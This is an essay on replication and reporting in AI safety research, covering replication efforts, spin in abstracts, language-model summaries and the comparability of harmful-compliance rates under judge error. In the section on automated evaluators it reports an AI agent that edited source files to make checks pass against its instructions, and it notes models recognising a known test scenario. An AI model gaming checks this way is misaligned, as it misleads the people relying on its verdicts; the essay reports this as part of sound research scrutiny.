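Suppose that in the invented paper on refusal training, the scoring script passes only the first 50 words of each answer to the judge, and the trained model tends to open with a warning and then comply. Anyone who reruns the script will get 8% harmful compliance again. Anyone who writes a new script from the paper's description would probably judge whole answers and get a higher figure. Neither person would notice if benchmark A were a poor sample of harmful requests. If someone repeated the training on a newer model that complied with only 3% of the prompts beforehand, the reduction could be at most 3 points, but that wouldn't mean the original 12-point reduction was wrong.

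In an early example of reimplementation in interpretability, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined claims about circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out one task. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. They can disable a component in several ways, for example by replacing its activations with their average or with activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were very sensitive to these choices. A published score could therefore be accurate for one procedure and still describe the circuit poorly. Rerunning the original code with its original settings would not have revealed this sensitivity.

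Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed.

### Second Look Research

Second Look Research, a small organisation that replicates AI safety papers, ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. The idea began with *zroe1's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which the user zroe1 complained that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate. zroe1 wrote that one was mostly false but had good-looking statistics because of a very specific evaluation setup. The post doesn't name the papers, so readers can't check these claims. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that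 a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the team's later statement of its aims, is more cautious. It says that people asked to find bad papers will always come back with some, just as people asked to find haunted houses would. The team thinks influential papers are rarely plainly wrong and expects most replications to confirm the original with at most two very minor issues.

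Under these principles, the team first implements a paper exactly as written. It then looks for problems such as claims that fail a statistical test, effects that occur in only one model family, and limitations that are visible in the code but missing from the paper. If the result doesn't replicate, the team contacts the authors and tests several possible explanations. If none accounts for the failure, the team publishes what it did and says that it doesn't know the cause. If the authors still disagree with a replication, the team attaches their comment.

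The team has five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper influences discussion, policy or the practices of AI companies
- how much other important research depends on it
- how unlikely it seems to replicate or generalise
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is, because an early replication helps more people

These are sensible criteria for a team with little money, but they make the team's success rate hard to interpret. Choosing doubtful papers raises the share of failed replications, while choosing papers that are cheap to replicate could raise or lower it. The team is also considering letting the community vote on papers to reduce selection bias. Voting would involve more people in the choice, but estimating how often safety papers fail to replicate would require a random sample.

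Repeating an experiment on a new model is much cheaper once a working replication exists. Second Look puts the cost at $0 to $5,000 per paper, with rare exceptions. It plans to have a part-time undergraduate run selected experiments when a new model comes out, and a more experienced researcher read the results before publication. The estimate does not include getting the original code to work, and the fellows often found that the code was incomplete or its settings differed from the paper's. Writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. The earlier figure of 10 to 25 hours per paper therefore looks optimistic for a full replication.

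### One paper, several outcomes

One of the fellowship's published replications, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, repeats an experiment Lindsey published in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. He measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that word's direction, and found the word more strongly represented when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. The replicators found the same difference in all 14 open-weight models they tried, which ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters.

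The replicators also improved the comparison. Lindsey had compared the layer-by-layer measurements with zero, the value for a direction that has nothing in common with the activations. Measurements for unrelated words can also differ from zero, so the replicators used the range of values for words such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope" as their baseline. When they compared models by the layer with the largest difference, they searched 19 layers in every model, so deeper models did not have more chances to produce a large value by luck.

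The effect survived these stricter checks, but the replicators doubt that it involves metacognition (a model's awareness of its own thinking), because it occurs in models with fewer than a billion parameters and has no clear trend with size. They suspect a simpler mechanism that marks some words as worth attending to.

A separate replication, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, also found the effect. The effect was small compared with the spread of the raw measurements, so the author compared each word's value with its value when the prompt didn't mention that word. This removed variation between words and made the effect much easier to see.

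Another result from Lindsey's paper has not replicated as well. He added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything, and some Claude models could name the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case of the model naming the concept in tests with many vector strengths and several layers. It also cites work by Lederman and Mahowald on other large open models, which could detect that something was unusual but could not identify what it was.

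These null results don't show that Lindsey was wrong about Claude. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't read or change its activations and have to use other models. A failure on Llama could mean that the original experiment had a flaw or that Llama lacks an ability that Claude has. Distinguishing the two explanations requires access to Claude's activations.

All of these replications examine how models behave rather than testing an intervention. Most of the experiments that Second Look has listed for reruns also examine behavior, but it has announced a replication of a training method too. So far, its work provides little direct evidence on whether the published effects of safety methods replicate.

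### Models that have read the paper

Results from repeating an old experiment on a new model can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have learned about the paper in training. When Second Look proposed regular reruns, a reader pointed to a well-known experiment built around a fictional scenario. Newer models reportedly respond to this scenario with suspicion because their training data includes the paper and, in some cases, much of the fictional material. A changed result could mean that the model's behaviour has changed, or only that it recognises the test.

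For important experiments, Second Look suggests creating private datasets and scenarios. Researchers would have to run the new scenario on both the old model and the new one. Suppose that in the original scenario, a behaviour appears in 20% of runs on the old model and 5% on the new one. If the new scenario produces 20% and 19%, recognition of the original probably explains the drop. If it produces 20% and 5%, the behaviour itself has probably become rarer. Researchers can't make this comparison after a company withdraws the old model, which is a reason to write the new scenario early.

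### An evaluator that runs the code

Automation could reduce the time researchers spend on some of this work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code, attempts a replication and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. Three of the authors assessed the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures the human reviewers recorded, and another 51 they did not record.

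In one project, an AI researcher had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples and had not disclosed this. The evaluator used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The human reviewer had not noticed the problem. In a human-written project on unlearning, readers could rerun the main results, but the public code lacked the scripts for two of the paper's analyses. One was its test of robustness to attacks, which matters most if someone tries to recover the removed knowledge.

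Not all of the 51 extra failures are clear oversights by the reviewers. Many of the disagreements were about whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant. The evaluator also ran three times, and an item failed if any run failed it, which gave the evaluator more chances to find a fault. With 23 checklist items and 30 projects, there were at most 690 verdicts, so a false-alarm rate of about 3% per run would be enough to produce 51 extra failures if each failure was one item and the runs were independent. Although the reviewers had helped to build the evaluator, they rated its work above 4.7 out of 5, so most of its objections were probably reasonable.

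Bai and colleagues also report that the evaluator and the reviewers agreed more than 80% of the time. Because most items passed, an evaluator that approved everything would have agreed with the reviewers about 87% of the time. Under the same assumption about failures, Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.6, which is decent but less impressive than the raw percentage.

The evaluator's speed is a clearer advantage. It usually took under 30 minutes for an agent-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while people averaged 2.2 hours overall. However, in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so the team had to restrict its access. It also missed 20 failures that people caught, including a figure reported as an average over several tasks that came from only one. These problems make it more useful as a first check than as a replacement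 for a human replicator.

### When authors correct themselves

Some errors are in how a paper describes an experiment, not in its numbers. *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a filter for stories written by a language model. The filter was meant to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt, and to fail extremely rarely. People searched for examples that the filter got wrong, and the researchers trained it on those examples. After this training, people found it harder to fool the filter, and it performed no worse on ordinary examples.

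Later that year, Redwood published a much less favourable retrospective. The filter still failed on some randomly drawn examples, and the additional training had not made those failures rarer. This had first looked like the absence of a side effect, but was now seen as a failure to reach the project's main goal. Redwood also added a note to the original post saying that its tone had been too positive. Rerunning the code would not have led to this correction, because it would have confirmed the original numbers.

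### Whether anyone needs a replication team

In the discussion of *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, one reader suggested that AI companies already replicate useful work privately, since they will want to adopt any effective safety technique and will test it first. The team replied that it doubted this was happening, that outsiders wouldn't see the results anyway, and that checking papers takes up the time of the companies' safety researchers.

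Companies publish some replications. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, extended a finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team found the same effect under a wider range of conditions. But this was a striking result that led to a new conference paper. A company that tries a published safety method and finds it useless has little reason to publish that result. Private replication could therefore protect the company while leaving everyone else with the original claim.

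Another reader argued that important results attract scrutiny anyway, and a good deal of evidence supports this. At least three groups re-examined Lindsey's paper, and the finding on insecure code drew critics as well as supporters. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeated the fine-tuning on the released data and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. The model answered that it would make kindness mandatory. One kind answer can't refute a claim about how often malicious answers occur, but the post shows that people were checking the result.

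The team argues that results should be scrutinised before other research depends on them. This is reasonable, but the team gives little evidence for it. A reader asked for a safety paper from the last five years that had gone unquestioned for so long that an early replication would have saved effort. The team offered the Redwood paper, which its own authors corrected within months. The team avoids criticising papers it hasn't fully replicated, which is fair to their authors but leaves it without a better public example. The strongest case for a replication team is probably that many papers are not famous enough to attract critics but still influence what others build.

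### Two proposals

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for interpretability research, where people could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time after publication. These discussions would produce guidelines, such as running a method on a random model to check that it finds nothing. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these failed, the platform would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert people following those claims.

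This record of dependencies is the most useful part of the proposal, because without it only people who happen to read a failed replication would learn about it. The proposal depends on researchers doing a lot of unpaid work, and a public portfolio of reviews may not be enough reward. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have users.

The other proposal would make it possible to replicate claims that nobody outside a company can currently check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the conference to require authors to list every claim that a highly capable model is safe enough or adequately protected. For each claim, authors would state the model version tested, the test conditions and the uncertainty. By default, they would publish the prompts, code and scoring rules. If publication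 would be dangerous, a confidential panel could examine the material instead. If that were also impossible, the claim could appear as context but could not support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

The list would come first, followed in the second year by a trial of the panel with at most five papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, so nearly all papers would get only a check that the forms are complete and coherent. This check can still be useful, because a reviewer reading the list should catch errors like the one in the proposal's sample entry, which says that training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71% to 94%.

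A more serious limit is that companies publish many of their most consequential claims in system cards, which don't go through NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to the conference because they value the legitimacy of peer review. Companies may value it less if they have to show confidential tests to outsiders. The rules also mainly cover the largest models and tests of dangerous capabilities, so a paper on refusal training in a small model would usually be exempt.

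## What is lost when a paper is read only through its abstract

Many people who use a safety paper's result spend a minute or two on the abstract, though replicating the paper can take a researcher days. In medicine, abstracts are free and quick to read, while journals often charge for the full article. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that clinicians were 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article, and that the abstract alone was enough to change most clinicians' decisions about care.

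Most machine-learning papers are free to read in full, so length is a bigger reason than cost for reading only the abstract. If an abstract has about 200 words and a paper about 8,000, the abstracts of 50,000 papers contain 10 million words and the full papers contain 400 million. Abstracts are also easier for software to process because they are plain text, without the tables and figures that hold most of the results.

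### What a count of abstracts can establish

In 2026, a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

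Abstracts suit this kind of question because authors nearly always state their topic there. But safety papers are rare, so even a small error rate matters. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, more than 500 of the 2,328 papers it labelled as safety would be mistakes. The early years suggest that its false-alarm rate was lower. In 2019 it labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so the rate that year was at most 0.3%. The same rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026, so most of the growth is probably real. The rate may have risen, though, if authors now mention safety in their abstracts because the topic is popular.

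The team had to search the full texts to find out which organisations and funders were behind the safety papers. Anyone who wants to know whether the methods work would have to do the same, because the classification, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's survey, records what people work on but not effects, baselines or side effects. When an abstract includes a number, a reader can't tell whether it is the paper's typical result or its best one.

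### Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data warrant. It can occur even when every number is correct, and *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) explicitly includes unintentional cases.

The SPIIN trial is the best-known experiment on how spin affects readers. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, took published abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one original or one rewritten abstract. The mean ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

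| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.03 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| How important was the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

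The 95% interval for the first difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be negligible or about twice as large as the estimate. The clinicians were not especially gullible, since both groups doubted the treatment and the group that read the spun abstracts thought the studies less rigorous. That group was also more interested in the full article, where it might have found the missing context.

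The rewriting changed both the wording and the results reported. In a pair of abstracts reprinted by Yun and colleagues, a breast-cancer drug is "as effective as" its comparator in the original and "not more effective" in the rewritten version, which also adds the death rates and a further outcome. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of favourable wording and omitted results, and can't show which mattered more.

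It's unclear how much this affects what doctors do. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre mentions a second study that found no such effect on doctors' ratings. Researchers have mostly counted how often spin occurs. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined its effect on readers.

The abstract of the SPIIN paper also seems to contain a misprint. It gives the interval for the difference in rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, with a p-value of 0.034. An interval that includes zero doesn't fit that p-value, and an interval centred on −0.59 that starts at −1.13 should end at −0.05, so a minus sign is probably missing. The review of 35 reports repeats the interval. A database that copied it would record a significant difference as non-significant.

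Readers of the full text may still encounter spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts and 67% of the main texts. In *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* (Velde, van Heteren and colleagues, 2021), the abstract's conclusion was stronger than the full text's in only 13% of cases. So authors who oversell a result in the abstract often do the same in the paper. The main advantage of the full text is probably its tables, which let readers check the authors' interpretation and may reveal harms that the abstract leaves out. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* found that 26.6% of 128 abstracts omitted or played down harms.

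The closest evidence from machine learning is about medical prediction. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to diagnose patients or predict what would happen to them. Of the 71 abstracts that reported how well the model separated patients with and without the outcome, 53 (75%) gave no measure of uncertainty. The measure was also missing from 53 (65%) of the 81 main texts that reported this result, so reading the full papers would add relatively few measures of uncertainty.

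They also found that 21 of the 152 abstracts recommended a model for daily practice, and 20 of those came from studies without external validation, a test on data from another source. In the main texts, 74 studies recommended clinical use without external validation, so such recommendations were less common in the abstracts.

### When the reader is a language model

Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment more than it had raised the clinicians' ratings. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three models rated the treatment from these summaries. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians, who had read the abstracts.

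Spin affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings more than clinicians', even though the model correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time when asked directly. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts can reduce the effect, but this only helps people who know to use them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody checked whether the plain-language summaries would mislead human readers to the same extent.

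Language models may have to rely on abstracts because of paywalls and copyright. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines whether this could make them too confident. Thelwall gave the full text of articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Of about 34,000 articles, 14,149 had usable scores for all three sections.

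In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in every section. In the other six journals, which cover agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability, claims were weakest in the discussion. The strongest claims were in the abstract in some of these six, including healthcare and chemistry, and in the conclusion in others. Most of the differences were statistically significant. Someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion would therefore miss the section where authors are most cautious.

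Thelwall notes that he tested one model, one publisher and few journals. A bigger limitation is that the model always had the whole article, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have answered from the abstract alone. A direct test would ask a model about the same result twice, once with only the abstract and once with the full text, and compare how confident its answers were. Thelwall's design would also be hard to apply to machine-learning papers that have no separate discussion section.

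Summaries can also distort a source by broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a restriction on whom it applied to, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained such a conclusion, and the table shows the share among their summaries.

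| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But the share with broad conclusions was still twice as high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries as for the originals, so the lack of a significant difference isn't very reassuring.

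Their paper also misreads odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, an error described earlier in medical reports. It reports that the LLaMA 3.3 summaries were about 39 times more likely than the originals to contain generalised conclusions, but 39 is the odds ratio. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the originals and in 76% to 93% of the summaries, depending on the prompt, which makes them about four to five times as common in the summaries. The abstract's "nearly five times more likely" is also an odds ratio, from a comparison with summaries written by medical experts.

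Some of these changes are minor. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough to count as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. For safety papers, this measure might miss the more serious problem of omitted baselines and numbers. Machine-learning abstracts often already use the present tense ("our method reduces harmful answers"), so a summary could leave out the baseline and every number without becoming more general by this definition.

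Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific claims. The models judged unqualified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to be more broadly applicable and more credible than laypeople or most scientists did. That fits the earlier result, but the models were rating claims rather than writing summaries.

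*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is more favourable to the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer, and none of the answers contained invented or distorted statements. Both models left things out, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted more than the smaller models did. A database of effects can be incomplete in the same way even if every entry is accurate.

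### The invented paper as a database entry

Suppose someone builds a database of safety methods from abstracts and includes the invented paper on refusal training. Its abstract reports "60% fewer harmful answers", which gives them an outcome and a relative change. They have to guess every other field or leave it blank.

| Field | Entry from the abstract | Likely interpretation | Result in the full paper |
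|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −60% | The training removes most harmful answers | True on benchmark A, but almost no change on B |
| Baseline | Blank | The authors compared it with the untreated model only | A one-line instruction did almost as well |
| Side effects | Blank | There were none | Wrongful refusals almost tripled |
| Uncertainty | Blank | The figure is exact | The advantage over the instruction could be chance |

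The database would rank refusal training as a highly effective method with no known drawbacks. Marking a blank as "not stated in the abstract" would at least stop people from reading it as zero.

The database would also penalise teams for writing honest abstracts. If a second team got identical results but mentioned both benchmarks in its abstract, the database might store the average of the 60% and 8% reductions, which is 34%. The first team's training would then look almost twice as effective as the second team's, even though only their abstracts differed.

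Adding more papers wouldn't fix this. Suppose each abstract overstates the effect by 3 percentage points on average, and that individual entries vary around that inflated value with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 100 papers, the 95% interval around the average is only

$$\pm\,1.96 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{100}} \approx \pm 0.8 \text{ points}$$

but it is centred 3 points too high. More papers would make the interval narrower without moving it closer to the truth.

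Searching by abstract also introduces bias. Someone looking for evidence on wrongful refusals would miss the invented paper, because its abstract doesn't mention them. If authors are more likely to mention this side effect when it is small, the search will mostly find papers in which it is small. Extracting results from the full text avoids the blank fields, but only for papers the search finds.

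### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that asks them to judge whether the claims in the abstract match the paper's results. This may prompt some of them to tone down a claim, which is worth the small effort it takes. But an honest answer for the invented paper could still be yes, since compliance on benchmark A did fall by 60%.

The weakness is that a claim can match one result while misrepresenting the results as a whole. More specific questions would be harder to answer with a simple yes:

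- Which table contains the number in the abstract, and what is the baseline?
- What was the smallest effect on the same outcome?
- Which measured side effect got worse, and by how much?

Authors could answer these questions in a few minutes, and a reviewer could check the answers against the tables almost as quickly. The reviewer still wouldn't find a benchmark missing from the whole paper, but would more easily notice one missing only from the abstract.

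### A count that is missing

No one seems to have published a count of how often the abstracts of safety papers state an effect or name a baseline. The nearest figure comes from Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited applied papers and found that authors disclosed a model's reasoning setting about ten times as often in the full text as in the abstract. But authors have more reason to put an effect in the abstract than a technical detail like this.

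The conference classification would be a good starting point for a proper count. It lists 656 papers under alignment training and safeguards, the two topics most likely to contain tests of interventions. A random sample of about 240 would estimate the percentage with any given feature to within 5 percentage points. One pair of coders would read only the abstracts and record whether each gives an effect, the rates behind it, a baseline, a side effect and a measure of uncertainty. A second pair would record every effect on the same outcome in the full text, without seeing the first pair's records.

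Comparing the two sets would show whether authors tend to put their best result in the abstract. If a paper reports four benchmarks and the authors choose one for the abstract without regard to its result, it will have the largest effect 25% of the time. If the abstracts of 70% of such papers gave the largest effect, that would be strong evidence of selection. Some authors might choose the best-known benchmark and happen to have their best result on it, so the coders should also note whether the paper names a main benchmark in advance.

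A language model could do the first part much faster. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model flagged possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 psychiatry abstracts. On 60 abstracts with known answers, it had caught every case of spin but also flagged 9% of the ratings of clean abstracts. If those error rates held for the larger set, the true share $\pi$ would satisfy

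$$0.446 = \pi + 0.09\,(1-\pi)$$

which gives about 39%. Safety researchers would need a similar set of hand-coded abstracts to make this correction. They would still need people or software to read the full papers for the second part, because a result that the authors left out of the abstract can't be found there.

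## When results from different papers can be compared

Even when the full texts of two papers supply the baselines and side effects that their abstracts omit, their numbers may measure different things. If a model complies with 8% of harmful prompts after one team's refusal training and 15% after another team's, the first method isn't necessarily better. The second team may have given the model several chances to fail on each prompt, used a stricter judge, or started from a less cautious model.

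Chouldechova and colleagues argue that readers want to compare estimands, the quantities that the reported rates are meant to estimate. They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim in question. The second is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate measures its own estimand well.

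Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial whose outcome is three-year survival. Suppose the researchers counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three years in the control group. The comparison would be invalid however small the p-value, because adding patients would only give more precise estimates of two different quantities. Medical researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found close equivalents in well-cited AI papers.

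An estimand for a safety result needs a criterion for what counts as harmful, a population of prompts, the conditions of the test, and a rule for combining several answers to one prompt. With one answer per prompt, it is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,\right]$$

where $P$ is a prompt drawn from the population $\mathcal{D}$, $L(P)$ is the model's answer, and $s$ equals 1 if the answer really is harmful. In practice, researchers use a benchmark in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine counting an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could do perfectly without measuring safety at all.

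They also point out that using the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparable results. If developers trained the newer of two models on the benchmark's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in both models. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions apply the same definition of toxic speech.

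### The number of attempts

The chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of tries, as in the earlier example of 100 attempts. If a model complies with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent tries, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the invented paper on refusal training, compliance on benchmark A falls from 20% to 8% with one try per prompt. If every prompt has the same chance $p$ of compliance on each try, the trained model complies at least once in ten tries on $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%, of prompts. A reader who compared this with the untreated model's 20% on a single try would wrongly conclude that the training had almost tripled harmful compliance.

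| Tries per prompt | Untreated model | Trained model | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 33 points | 49% |
| 10 | 89% | 57% | 33 points | 37% |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 2 points | 2% |

Every row describes the same two models, so two papers could report reductions of 60% and 2% for the same method and both be correct. Which row matters depends on the users a developer is worried about. The top row best represents users who ask once and give up, and the bottom row best represents those who keep asking.

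Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method of eliciting harmful answers succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 answers per prompt for the first method and selected the most promising, but had judged only a single answer per prompt for the second. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. The first method may still be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

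Readers can't use the formula to convert a published single-try rate into a ten-try rate, because a model's compliance rate can vary from prompt to prompt. If the trained model always complies with 8% of the prompts and never with the rest, its rate over ten tries is still 8%. If it complies 16% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half, its ten-try rate is 41%. The 57% in the table assumes the same 8% rate on every prompt, so it is an upper limit. The ranking of two models can also reverse. A model that complies 5% of the time on every prompt has a lower single-try rate than the model that always complies with 8% of them, but its ten-try rate is 40%, compared with 8% for the other model.

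Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiment. Under most of the settings they tried, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries varied with how the harmful answers were spread across prompts. Authors could avoid this problem by publishing the number of harmful answers to each prompt. Many papers don't define the rate clearly, and the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

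Two results labelled "Top-1" may not be comparable, because different papers use the label for different quantities. Suppose researchers test two wordings of each prompt, and each wording gets a harmful answer on a different half of the prompts. The success rate is 100% if they count the better wording for each prompt, but 50% if they use the same wording for every prompt.

### Judge error

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge correctly flags a share $q_1\theta$ of all answers and wrongly flags a share $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$, so the observed rate is

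$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a true rate of 20% is measured as 26% (0.18 + 0.08), and a true rate of 8% is measured as 16.4% (0.072 + 0.092). The true reduction is 60%, but the measured reduction is 37%, and more than half of the answers flagged after training are false positives.

Judge errors distort the absolute difference less than the relative reduction. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0.8 here, so 12 points become 9.6. False alarms distort a rate more when harmful answers are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. With this judge, even a perfect intervention would appear to leave 10% of answers harmful, so no method could show a relative reduction of more than 62%.

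Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a calibration set of answers that people have also labelled. The calibration set has to be fairly large. Suppose people label 100 answers as harmless and the judge passes 90 of them. The 95% interval for specificity is roughly 0.84 to 0.96, and that uncertainty alone allows a corrected rate for the trained model of anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. The corrected difference between the two models varies only from about 11 to 13 points, because the same error affects both rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when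 the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the formula would multiply any error in the observed rate by five.

All of this assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' answers. Safety training can easily make that assumption false, because it changes how a model writes. A trained model might explain at length why a request is dangerous, and the judge might mistake the explanation for help. Or the model might apologise and then comply, which a judge that looks for apologies would count as a refusal. In the invented cases below, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are always 0.9 on the untreated model.

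| True rates, before and after | Sensitivity and specificity on the trained model | Observed rates | True reduction | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 8% | 0.9 and 0.9 | 26% and 16.4% | 60% | 37% |
| 20% and 8% | 0.9 and 0.8 | 26% and 25.6% | 60% | 2% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.5 and 0.98 | 26% and 11.6% | 0% | 55% |

Two models' measured rates of harmful answers may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate overall on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harmful answers half of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The first model appears to have a rate of 46% and the second 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second.

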